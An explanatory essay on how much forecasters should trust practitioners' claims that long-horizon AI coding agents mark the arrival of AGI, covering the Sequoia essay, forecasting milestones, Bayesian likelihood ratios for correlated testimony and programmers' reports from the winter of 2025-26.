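# Forecasting AGI from reports that long-horizon agents have arrived: users' testimony and benchmark evidence

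## The claim that AGI arrived with long-horizon agents

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed exact definition, but it usually means an AI system with roughly the range of abilities of a human mind, unlike a program that can only play chess or only sort photographs. People have forecast its arrival for decades because a machine that could do most human work would change nearly everything about an economy. Since early 2026, forecasters have had a new kind of evidence to consider, as investors, programmers and AI company staff have reported that AGI is already here. Most of them cite AI agents that can work alone for hours. Whether such a report should change a forecast depends first on what the person making it means by AGI.

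### The Sequoia essay

In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, made an unusually plain version of the claim in *2026: This is AGI*. They recall asking leading researchers, years earlier, how they defined AGI. The researchers answered that they each had a private definition but would know AGI when they saw it. Grady and Huang define it as "the ability to figure things out".

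They break that ability into three ingredients and match each to a stage in the recent history of language models. Baseline knowledge comes from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and it powered the original ChatGPT in 2022. Reasoning comes from computing for longer before answering, as OpenAI's o1 did in late 2024. Iteration means trying something, noticing the mistake and trying again. They say it arrived around the turn of 2026, when Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and its rivals crossed a capability threshold, but they give no measurement that would locate that threshold.

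Grady and Huang's main example is a recruiting job. A founder asks an agent to find a developer relations lead, someone who represents a company to programmers. The agent searches LinkedIn by job title and gets hundreds of profiles, but it's hard to tell from these who is good at the job. So it searches YouTube for conference talks, finds more than 50 speakers, and checks them against Twitter, where about a dozen have a real following. Next it looks for people who have posted less in the past three months, on the theory that they may be tired of their jobs. Of the three who remain, one has just changed jobs and another runs a company that has just raised money, so the agent drafts an email to the third. The whole task takes 31 minutes. Grady and Huang don't name the founder or report whether the candidate wrote back, so the story illustrates the kind of work they have in mind better than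 it shows how often agents do it well.

Grady and Huang acknowledge that agents still make things up, lose track of what they were doing and sometimes head confidently in the wrong direction. Near the end of the essay they estimate that agents can work reliably for about 30 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier statement that agents, like people, can work for hours unsupervised. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, had found that this length was doubling about every seven months. Grady and Huang extrapolate from that trend to tasks that take an expert a day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037. That schedule already looked slow in April, when the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the current doubling time at four to four and a half months.

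"We are investors", they write, and they disclaim any authority to propose a technical definition. Their definition is functional and concerns what a customer can get done. It is also convenient for their business. Grady co-leads the firm, and according to The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*, he and Huang joined an all-out effort to charm the founders of Etched, a maker of AI chips, around a funding round. This doesn't make the essay wrong, but it does make the description of the agents, which other people can check, much more interesting than the headline.

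### What a long-horizon agent is

A long-horizon agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, for minutes to days, and corrects its own errors. The language model at its centre only produces text, so it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Claude Code is one example. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* illustrates the loop with a request to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the error message, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The result of each step goes back to the model as text, which the model uses to produce the next step.

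OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a day-long version of that loop. An OpenAI employee gave Codex, the company's coding agent, an empty project folder and a detailed specification for a design tool, the kind of program people use to lay out app screens. Codex ran for about 25 hours without interruption, using about 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and producing about 30,000 lines of code. The tool included live collaboration between users and a history they could rewind.

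The employee credits several text files with keeping the run on course. One froze the specification. Another divided the work into milestones, each with its own checks, and required the agent to repair any failure before moving on. A third gave working instructions, and a running log let the employee leave for hours and still see what had happened. The result was "not perfect or production-ready", but it worked well enough to test. This was a single run on a task that the company's own employee chose, and a person defined "finished" in advance.

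Such a performance depends on the harness as well as the model. An engineer at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 the same one-sentence request, for a program that makes retro video games, with and without an elaborate harness. Without the harness, the model produced a program that looked right, but the characters didn't respond to any key when the engineer played the game. With separate agents to plan, build and test, the game was playable but rough, and the run cost more than 20 times as much. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer could remove part of the harness, and on a different project the new model built coherently for over two hours without that part.

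So a report that "agents can now do this" describes a model, a harness and a budget together. Huang seems to have moved toward this view. By April, her three ingredients were models, tools and harnesses, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026).

### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says "AGI is here" may be claiming any of the following, or all of them:

- AI capability jumped recently.
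- Present systems meet some definition of AGI.
- A much stronger milestone, such as AI that can take over AI research, is near.

Comparing older and newer systems on the same work can show a jump in capability. Showing that a system is AGI requires first choosing a definition of AGI, and there are many.

OpenAI's charter sets a demanding standard for AGI, requiring "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes this standard while arguing that the term mostly serves the people raising money on it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford used a far easier standard in 2023, when they declared that AGI had arrived because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. AI researcher Joscha Bach wants a system that learns better than people do from far less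 reading, a standard today's models fail to meet. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser) compares these last two views and notes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago.

The most prominent recent declarations did not define AGI. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI had been reached, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. Even a good benchmark leaves room for argument, because the score can depend on the harness. On ARC-AGI-3, which places an agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning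 between requests.

The wording of a question alone can move a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every human occupation.

Even if we accept Grady and Huang's definition of AGI and agree that the agents of January 2026 met it, that gives us no reason to expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 rather than 2045. The agents' ability to figure things out in January 2026 would be the same in either case. More specific facts about the agents might favor one date over the other. For example, one agent kept going for 25 hours, and a newer model needed less scaffolding than the one before it. These facts are evidence about the rate of progress whether or not anyone calls the result AGI.

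A strict definition can mislead in the opposite direction, because AI research might run without people before Bach's efficient learner exists. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote in December 2025 that the two most plausible limits of current AI were in learning on the job and learning from little data. He was not sure that AI needed either ability to speed up AI research dramatically.

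Some people accept that long-horizon agents are capable but don't call them AGI. Ben Goertzel, who supported AGI research when it was unfashionable, told Musser that Astra helps him get more done, but only by doing faster what he could do himself. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. His point about speed matches what many users report, but his point about creativity is harder to defend for AI in general. That same month, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, answering one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Astra had then formalized and verified the proof. The AGI Society points out that the model that found the proof was a different system from Astra, so Goertzel could be right about the model he used and still be wrong about what AI could do by then.

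### The milestones forecasters use instead

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, says in a footnote to its December 2025 model that it has "basically abandon[ed] the term" AGI in its own work, except as a loose name for a set of milestones. Three of those milestones matter most here.

- An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's model, AC could replace the company's whole coding staff, working at least as fast as human coders without AI, on 5% of the company's computing power.
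- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) extends this to research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it as roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Besides coding, this takes research taste: choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.
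- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists at nearly every kind of mental work. The model's version could fully automate 95% of American remote jobs after three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources, though not necessarily all of them at once.

Each definition refers to a choice or a job that one can at least picture, so two forecasters who disagree about SAR disagree about the world rather than the meaning of the term. The milestones also form a causal chain. An AC speeds up the experiments that lead to a SAR, and a company with a SAR can use it to build better AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi expects that last step to lead quickly to TED-AI, which is why a milestone confined to AI companies matters to people outside them.

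These milestones are still hard to observe. No company will dismiss its engineers to test whether it has an Automated Coder (AC), so forecasters need a measurable proxy, and any proxy is only loosely linked to the milestone. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it did not know how long a task an agent would have to master to count as an AC, or whether any finite length would be enough.

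By these definitions, the Sequoia essay claims rather little. An agent that is reliable for half an hour is far from one that a company would keep over its whole engineering staff, and Kokotajlo's median date for AC, even after he brought it forward in April, was mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues made a stronger claim in November. They all judged that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their largest single reason was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing.

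### Testimony and systematic evaluation

Evidence about how close these milestones are comes from practitioner testimony and systematic evaluation. Testimony is what people who use AI in their own work say about what it can do or how much it helps them. *AGI is Here*, a forum post of February 2026, is purely testimony, written after a little over two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6. A commenter on *AGI is here* complained that such posts amount to heavy users announcing that they are amazed or frightened. The author replied that readers could try the models and judge for themselves. In systematic evaluation, someone fixes the tasks or the measure and records what happens, as in timed trials, benchmarks, counts of finished work and outside investigations. Forecasters use both kinds of evidence. In its April update, the AI Futures Project called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence on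 coding automation, but it also gave a little weight to company researchers who kept insisting that automated research was close. The two kinds of evidence can give very different numbers. In its December 2025 model, the group cites Anthropic researchers who said that AI had more than doubled their productivity and, in the same footnote, a METR experiment in which people systematically overestimated how much AI was helping them.

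## How much a report should move a belief

Suppose a programmer writes that the newest coding agent is far better than the last one. She may be right, but she might have written the same thing about a slightly better agent, because she likes new tools. How much her report should move a forecaster's belief depends on how much more likely she was to write it if the agent is far better than if it is only slightly better.

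### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic. It is simplest with odds. A claim with a probability of 20% has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and the rule is:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

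Suppose the probability that agents have recently made a large jump is 20%. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) An enthusiast has a 90% chance of praising the new agent if there was a jump and a 60% chance if there wasn't. His praise is 1.5 times as likely if there was a jump, so it raises the probability from 20% to 27%. A known sceptic has a 50% chance of announcing a change of mind if there was a jump and a 5% chance if there wasn't. That announcement is 10 times as likely if there was a jump, so on its own it raises the probability from 20% to 71%.

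The same numbers also show how far to lower the belief when a user doesn't praise the agent. An enthusiast's disappointment has a ratio of 0.1/0.4, which lowers a 20% belief to 6%. A sceptic's has a ratio of 0.5/0.95, which lowers it only to 12%. So the enthusiast's complaints deserve much more attention than his praise.

A likelihood ratio applies to a particular claim, and a report's ratio is smaller for the milestones that forecasters care about than for the claim that there was a jump. Suppose an Automated Coder has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and a jump by now had a 40% chance of happening if it will arrive by then and a 15% chance if it won't. If the sceptic is reacting only to the jump, his change of mind has a ratio of about 2 for the Automated Coder, which raises its probability from 20% to 33%. The enthusiast's ratio falls to 1.1, which barely changes the probability.

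How a report reached the reader also affects how much it should move a belief. Suppose 100,000 people use an agent, and 1% of them would call it AGI after an ordinary release and 3% after a real jump. If a user picked at random calls it AGI, the likelihood ratio is 3. But a social media feed shows the most excited posts, and either 1,000 or 3,000 people are enough to fill it, so the ratio for "my feed is full of people calling this AGI" is close to 1. This is a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when the people observed differ systematically from those not observed. A reader can avoid much of it by choosing five colleagues before the release and asking all five afterwards.

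### Ten similar reports

If ten enthusiasts' reports each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and are independent, the ratios multiply to about 58, enough to raise the claim's probability from 20% to 94%. The reports are independent if, once we know whether the jump happened, learning what one enthusiast wrote tells us nothing more about what the others wrote. That is almost never true of people who can read each other's posts online.

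Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much dependence costs. Suppose n sources each estimate some quantity, their errors all have the same variance v, and every pair of errors has the same correlation r. The average of the estimates then has an error variance of v(1 + (n−1)r)/n. The average of m independent sources has an error variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that the n correlated ones are worth:

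m = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

With r = 0.5, ten sources count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. The ten enthusiasts' combined ratio is then 1.5 raised to the power 1.8, which is about 2 instead of 58, and the claim's probability rises from 20% to 34%. This calculation is exact when the errors follow a normal distribution with equal correlations and the sources all give the same estimate, but it is a rough guide for yes-or-no reports.

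| Correlation between errors | Ten sources are worth | Any number of sources is worth at most | Ten ratios of 1.5 combine to about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | no limit | 58 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.6 |

The third column is 1/r, the value that m approaches as n grows. At r = 0.5, an eleventh enthusiast adds less than a fiftieth of an independent source, and m stays below 2 however many more are added. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) called the result surprising and concluded that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

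Nobody knows the right r for posts about coding agents, but there are reasons to expect a high one. People read the same feeds, so they know what they are supposed to notice before they open the program. They pass around the same few examples. They are also all using the same product, so if an agent does well on small new projects and struggles with old tangled ones, everyone who tries it on a small new project will overrate it in the same way.

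Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, found the same pattern in older fields. In one case they describe, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other work they cite found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. In their mathematical model, the correlation between the pieces of information was central to how much experts agree, which suggests that two people with different temperaments who read the same feed will still agree a lot.

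The formula requires the correlation between errors, not the agreement between answers, because two perfect forecasters would always agree and nobody should discount them for it. One can measure that correlation only where someone knows the right answers, as researchers who use language models as judges do. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten such judges choose the better of two responses, on more than a thousand pairs with trusted labels. The errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even larger loss for nine judges from seven model families.

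More accurate judges were not more independent. Hossain and colleagues also tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Six leading models were worth 1.9, and adding five weaker, open-weight models doubled that to 3.8, because the weaker models made different mistakes. Even so, a majority vote of the three strong models alone was slightly more accurate, at 93% against 92%. Diversity among witnesses is useful, but it doesn't make up for frequent errors.

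These judges are machines assessing text, and people judging agents may be more or less alike than the machines are. Still, after reading nine posts by web developers, a forecaster will usually learn more from one by an accountant or kernel programmer than from a tenth by a web developer.

### The dispute over whether numbers count

Philosophers have argued over the same problem in terms of trust. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree about something the novice can't judge. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals, the experts' interests, and their track records.

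Goldman uses the likelihood ratio to work out how much evidence is added when X believes a claim and Y then believes it too. The ratio for both beliefs together is X's ratio multiplied by a second one, which is the probability that Y agrees with X if the claim is true, divided by the probability that Y agrees with X if it is false. If Y blindly follows X, as a disciple follows a guru, both probabilities are 1 and Y adds nothing. A Y who follows X only 40% of the time also adds nothing, as long as the figure is 40% whether or not the claim is true. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Someone who reposts impressive demonstrations depending on his mood fits the description well.

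Y's belief does add evidence if he might have caught X's mistake. He could have reached the belief independently, for instance by running the agent on his own work, or he could have checked X's reasons for errors.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. Jennifer Lackey (2013) goes further, arguing that even dependent beliefs can add support, because someone who relies on another person may first have checked that person's reliability. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett replies with an example in which a student cheats in a logic exam by looking at other students' papers. Anna has written one answer, and Beth and Chad have written the opposite. All three are equally good at logic, so the cheat should side with Beth and Chad, unless he saw Chad copy from Beth.

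Barnett tests agreement by asking whether one could have predicted it in advance. If Beth has a five-in-six chance of being right, the odds on her answer are 5 to 1. If Chad copies her blindly, his agreement leaves the odds at 5 to 1. If he copies but has an even chance of catching and correcting any mistake, he is twice as likely to agree when Beth is right than when she is wrong, so the odds become 10 to 1. If he works alone and is as good as Beth, his agreement raises the odds to 25 to 1.

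Reports can be redundant even when nobody copies anyone else. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge a chicken's sex from its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. Even if they discovered the method separately and never met, their unanimous verdict is still only 90% likely to be right, the same as one person's, because their agreement was predictable. Many reports about a new agent are like this. If the agent is good at small web apps and ten thousand people ask it for the same kind, we learn nothing new from the ten-thousandth delighted post.

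Barnett also imagines Dawn, who asks her three friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. She may well be more reliable than any of them, but her answer is no further evidence for someone who already knows what the three said. The same is often true of investors' essays and weekly round-ups. They can be the best single thing to read but add no evidence for a reader who has followed the original posts.

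The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that when we know nothing about how two experts are connected, we should presume they are independent until we find evidence against it. Goldman replied that people in one field commonly share influences even when neither has influenced the other. Goldman's seems clearly the better default for talk about AI agents, because trying an agent on serious work takdays while repeating someone else's verdict takes seconds. Coady draws on the economic idea of an information cascade, in which each person sees what earlier people chose and sensibly follows them instead of his own evidence. When a hundred companies adopt an agent in this way, their choices may contain no more information than the first few did.

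### Questions to ask of a witness

The likelihood ratio for a report depends on who makes it. Goldman's list was made for experts in general, and somewhat more specific questions are useful for reports about agents.

- What has the witness seen? Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. It is reasonable to believe him until one looks and finds that he is wearing a blindfold. Company researchers may have used models that nobody outside has touched. An investor has often heard about agents mainly from founders.
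- Can the witness judge what would have happened without AI? "This saved me a week" compares a week that happened with one that didn't. Someone who has done the same job many times by hand can make that comparison better than a beginner, though experience is no guarantee, since METR found that people overestimated how much AI was helping them.
- What does the witness gain by saying it? Shares in an AI company are the obvious case. Attention and standing among friends count too, and they also reward people who have built a reputation on doubting AI.
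- How often has the witness raised a false alarm? This is the most direct way to estimate the bottom half of the ratio. Somebody who announced a revolution after six of the last ten ordinary releases has about a 60% chance of announcing one after the next.
- How specific is the report? "It feels different" could follow almost any release. "It moved our billing system to a new database over the weekend, and all 900 old tests pass" could follow very few.
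- Can anyone else check the output? If so, the witness's character matters much less. OpenAI has every reason to boast of a mathematical proof by its model, but a proof that a computer can check is no weaker for that.

Grady and Huang's story about the recruiting agent is specific but poorly checked. *AGI is Here* draws on first-hand access but includes no output for readers to inspect.

A source's financial interest can make its favourable reports weak evidence without making them false, though people tend either to ignore it or to treat it as a refutation. Goldman cites a comparison by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached an unfavourable conclusion, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If half the drugs in each group deserved an unfavourable conclusion, and every unfavourable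 conclusion was deserved, then the company studies spared 90% of the bad drugs. The absence of an unfavourable conclusion in a company study would then have a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, in favour of the drug. For a nonprofit's study the limit is about 4. This calculation is too harsh on the companies if they tested better drugs, as they may have. Even if nobody lied and most of the favourable company studies were right, they would be weak evidence, because they would probably have been favourable anyway. An *unfavourable* report from the same source would be very informative.

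Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because the other experts one might consult also have it. His example is researchers who habitually exaggerate the strength of their findings to outsiders to attract funding. An AI company's staff, its investors and the founders who build on its models all benefit if people believe that agents work, so asking one group to confirm another's claims is a weak check.

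Alvin Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a novice can get about which experts to trust. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see who was right. Forecasts about AI also become easier to check once their dates arrive, and many from earlier years can now be checked.

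### What silence says

If hearing a report would raise the probability of a claim, then failing to hear it must lower that probability, at least a little. The AI Futures Project used this reasoning in a footnote to its April update to explain why it gave any weight to company researchers who expect automated coding soon. If nobody at the AI companies thought they could reach an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be fairly good evidence that it won't happen by then. Some of them do expect it, so that must count as some evidence that it will.

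Insiders' optimism can be weak evidence for a claim even when its absence would be strong evidence against it. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is a 98% chance that at least some insiders expect an Automated Coder by 2029 if one is coming by then, and an 80% chance if it isn't, since large companies usually contain a few optimists. Hearing from the optimists then multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.98/0.8, or about 1.2, while hearing from none would multiply them by 0.02/0.2, or 0.1. This fits the small weight the group gave to insiders' optimism, noting that many other researchers expect a longer wait.

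The optimists stood by their predictions in private as well as in public, which is a little more informative. If progress had stalled inside the companies, they would have been among the first to know, and some might have stopped making predictions.

Silence is stronger evidence against a claim when the person would probably have spoken if the claim were true. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* models a source that has a motive to say something but also needs to be accurate. If such a source stays silent, it probably doesn't believe what it would like to say. An AI company that could truthfully announce that it no longer needed human programmers would have strong commercial reasons to do so, and customers and journalists would test the announcement. If no company makes this announcement, that is decent evidence that none can truthfully make it. The evidence is weaker to the extent that a company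 might hide such an advance from competitors or regulators.

Silence among ordinary users is weaker evidence, because someone who gets poor results from an agent that everyone else is praising may well decide that they are using it wrong and keep quiet. This makes the praise look more unanimous than it is.

### The cost of discounting

A forecaster who gets used to dismissing reports can also go wrong, because users see things that tests leave out. A benchmark task needs a clear beginning and a way to score the result, while real work is full of vague requests, old code that nobody understands and colleagues who change their minds. If an agent became much better at coping with these, the improvement might show up first in users' reports. The AI Futures Project thought something like this may have happened in early 2026, when agents' usefulness outside METR's tests might have increased even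 more than their performance on those tests.

Reports also arrive earlier than results from a careful trial, which takes months to design, recruit for and analyse. By then the companies may have replaced the model, so a forecaster who waits for the trial may be describing the previous generation of agents. With the first set of numbers above, someone who ignored the converted sceptic would still put the chance of a recent jump at 20% when it should be 71%.

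The discount for correlation applies to dismissals as well as praise. Doubters also share feeds and screenshots, so ten people who laugh at the same mistake have given roughly one report. A forecaster who divides the praise by five but counts every dismissal in full will be biased toward doubt instead of belief.

The most informative reports are those a reader could not have predicted. A sceptic's conversion is one example, but it loses most of its value if he was persuaded by another convert's post. It is more informative if he changed his mind because the agent did a job that earlier models had failed, especially if the job was unlike anything in the demonstrations and he published the result.

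## What programmers reported in the winter of 2025–26

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and OpenAI followed with GPT-5.2 on 11 December (*Introducing GPT‑5.2*, 2025). Over the next three months, many programmers wrote that coding agents had suddenly become good. Their accounts are best read like medical case reports. Each describes one person's experience, usually that of someone with a reason to write it up. Many such accounts together can suggest an explanation, but they don't show how common the experience was.

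### Four early witnesses

Simon Willison co-created the web framework Django and writes a popular blog about language models, which readers can sponsor. He spent a weekend using a preview of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to rework one of his own programs. He writes in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025) that the model did most of the work on changes to 39 files. When the preview expired with some of the job unfinished, he switched back to the older Sonnet 4.5 and, by his account, kept working at the same pace. He thought Opus was an excellent model, but he couldn't say with confidence that his tasks had revealed a meaningful difference between the two models.

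Six weeks later, on 4 January, Willison (2026) was much surer. He wrote that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point, where small improvements move models across "an invisible capability line" and let them solve much harder problems. In the meantime he had used GPT-5.2 to port an HTML parser from Python to JavaScript in four and a half hours, which went better than he expected. His November test was better controlled, since he used the same harness on the same project and changed only the model. He saw no difference, but easy tasks can't distinguish two models that can both do them. His January view drew on harder tasks, and probably also on six weeks of reading other people's opinions.

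Willison's January post dates both models to November, although GPT-5.2 came out in December. His collection of posts about the inflection names GPT-5.1 instead. The difference matters a little because a programmer who noticed a change in November can't have been reacting to GPT-5.2.

Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, repeats the wrong date in *November Inflection* (2026). His short post also quotes Willison's sentence about the invisible line, so its only new witness is Adam Tornhill, who said he wrote his final lines of code in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming, and has directed agents since. Tornhill founded CodeScene, which makes tools for analysing code. The page for his talk in Craft Conference's *Adam Tornhill* (2026) warns of early productivity gains from AI that vanish as complexity grows, and Thoughtworks (2026) reported renewed interest in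 tools like his as coding agents spread. He therefore gains if companies use agents heavily and worry about the results. He is unlikely to be wrong about whether he still writes his own code, but we can't infer from this how much more he gets done.

Nathan Lambert had used coding agents for six to nine months when he wrote *Claude Code Hits Different* for his AI newsletter, Interconnects. He reported a meaningful jump "over the last few weeks" and compared the excitement to trying ChatGPT for the first time. He found it odd that the jump seemed to come at least weeks after Claude Code got the new model, and he suspected that a small change to the product had produced large gains, "real (or perceived)". The rest of his report is easier to trust because he volunteered a reason to doubt his own impression.

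Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and runs it at Anthropic, has an obvious interest in its success. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, Cherny said he had landed 259 pull requests (batches of changes to a program's shared code) in 30 days, or between eight and nine a day. He said they added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, and that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 wrote every line. This is far more specific than "it feels different", but to estimate a speed-up from it we would need to know how many pull requests Cherny landed in an ordinary month before agents, and roughly how big or important the changes were.

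Cherny's later accounts were consistent. In January he said that he had written no code for more than two months and that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated (Nolan, 2026). In June, Lichtenberg's *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* (2026) gave the figure as eight months, which puts his switch in mid-October, about six weeks before Opus 4.5 came out. Unless someone rounded up, he stopped typing code while using an older model or an unreleased one, so his switch is poor evidence that something happened in late November.

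He has also described the checks and human work that surround the model. In September 2026, in another post that Willison quotes, he listed automated tests, code reviews, security reviews and programs that feed the software random input every day. Without these, he said, you can end up with a mess. When people asked in February why Anthropic still hired developers, he answered that someone has to prompt the Claudes, talk to customers and decide what to build next.

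### Karpathy in October and in February

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, seems like a convert forecasters should listen to. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that agents "just don't work". In February 2026 he wrote, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

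Karpathy did reverse his view, but by less than those two quotations suggest. In October he meant an agent you could hire like an employee or an intern, a definition that Willison (2025) remarked on at the time. He thought such agents were about a decade away, because existing ones couldn't learn continually or operate a computer well. In the same conversation he called Claude and Codex extremely impressive and said he used them daily. By February he was judging agents by a lower standard, whether they could carry out large programming tasks, and he was harsher about the autumn's tools than he had been at the time. In a later interview, which Dubach summarises in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he was milder again, calling those tools "kind of helpful".

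His October complaint came from the just over a month he had spent writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that build a small ChatGPT-like system from start to finish. The agents kept assuming that he was using a standard component to coordinate eight processors, though he had written his own. They also bloated the code and called outdated functions, and he concluded that they were "not net useful" there. He found them useful for routine code, and for rewriting one component in a language he knew less well, where he could check the result against a working version and tests.

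Karpathy went from 80% manual coding and 20% agents in November to the reverse in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In a later Decoder article, he gave the example of a video analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes. Three months earlier, it would have taken him a weekend. He still advised programmers to watch agents "like a hawk", because they built on wrong assumptions and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He thought the main benefit was that he could attempt more projects, and that speed was secondary.

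A dashboard is a much more conventional program than nanochat, so the task may explain some of the contrast. But Willison reported that by March Karpathy had also built a system in which an agent runs hundreds of experiments to find better ways of training nanochat. Tuning a finished program against a score is easier than writing an unusual one from scratch, but he was now giving agents long stretches of work on the same project where he had found them a hindrance. He didn't join Anthropic until May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), so he wasn't yet promoting an employer's product.

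Several other sceptics changed their minds that winter. Max Woolf, a data scientist who had doubted coding agents, tried to make the new models fail on tasks that would have taken him months, and reported that they kept doing them correctly. Chris Ashworth, who runs a company that makes theatre software, had for two years thought AI coding tools were garbage, but in January he used them to build a polished lighting program in a few days for an audience of three people. The computer scientist Donald Knuth learned in late February that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. Knuth's report is the strongest, because mathematicians can check the solution themselves. However, Willison gathered all three reports under a label about November's inflection point, so he would have left out anyone whose opinion stayed the same.

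### A dissent and a reply

One user of the forum LessWrong tried Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, found the enthusiasts' experiences completely alien, and saw "basically no change since August". To build a note-taking app from scratch, the user gave the agent a detailed specification, an architecture and a step-by-step plan, and told it to write tests first and ask questions freely. The user also tried giving it only a minimal list of features and letting it decide the rest. With both approaches, the agent needed constant hand-holding, and its own tests missed too many of its bugs.

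The user called this a very preliminary opinion and said that lack of skill might be the cause. But after earlier breaks from heavy coding, the user had also gotten the impression of a massive leap from other people's reports, then lost it on going back to work.

A developer who works on a million lines of TypeScript replied that Opus 4.5 was "quite a step up" from Sonnet 4.5. The developer had for some time used a private test, which was to convert about 2,000 lines of test cases from an old framework to a new one. Opus managed it after a few corrections to the first 300 lines. Sonnet had taken three times as long, at a similar cost, and produced buggier code. The developer now used agents for 80–90% of code changes, whereas earlier models hadn't been worth the effort.

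These two disagreed less than they first seemed to. The developer granted that the hype was excessive, wouldn't leave the agent unsupervised and still designed every system personally. The dissenter granted that models might be decent at translating existing code into another form. They probably differed because one request determined the result more completely than the other. Old test cases specify exactly what the new ones must do, while a note-taking app "to my tastes" leaves many small decisions open. Lambert's experience complicates this explanation, since he found that agents did better on new projects than on large production codebases. He may have been less particular about the result, or his new projects may have been more ordinary.

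The developer's comparison is better evidence about the model than most of the winter's praise, because the task was chosen in advance and both models attempted it. The dissenter's report is useful evidence against the claim that agents could now build anything from a description, since one serious attempt that failed is enough to count against a claim that general.

### "Something Big Is Happening"

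The most widely read report of the winter, and among the least careful, was a February essay by Matt Shumer. He runs OthersideAI, which makes an AI writing tool, and invests in AI companies. In the version Fortune published, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), he says that he is "no longer needed for the actual technical work" of his job. He says he describes an app in plain English, leaves for four hours and returns to a finished, usually perfect product that the agent has clicked through and tested. He warns that the same is about to happen to lawyers, accountants and everyone else who works at a screen.

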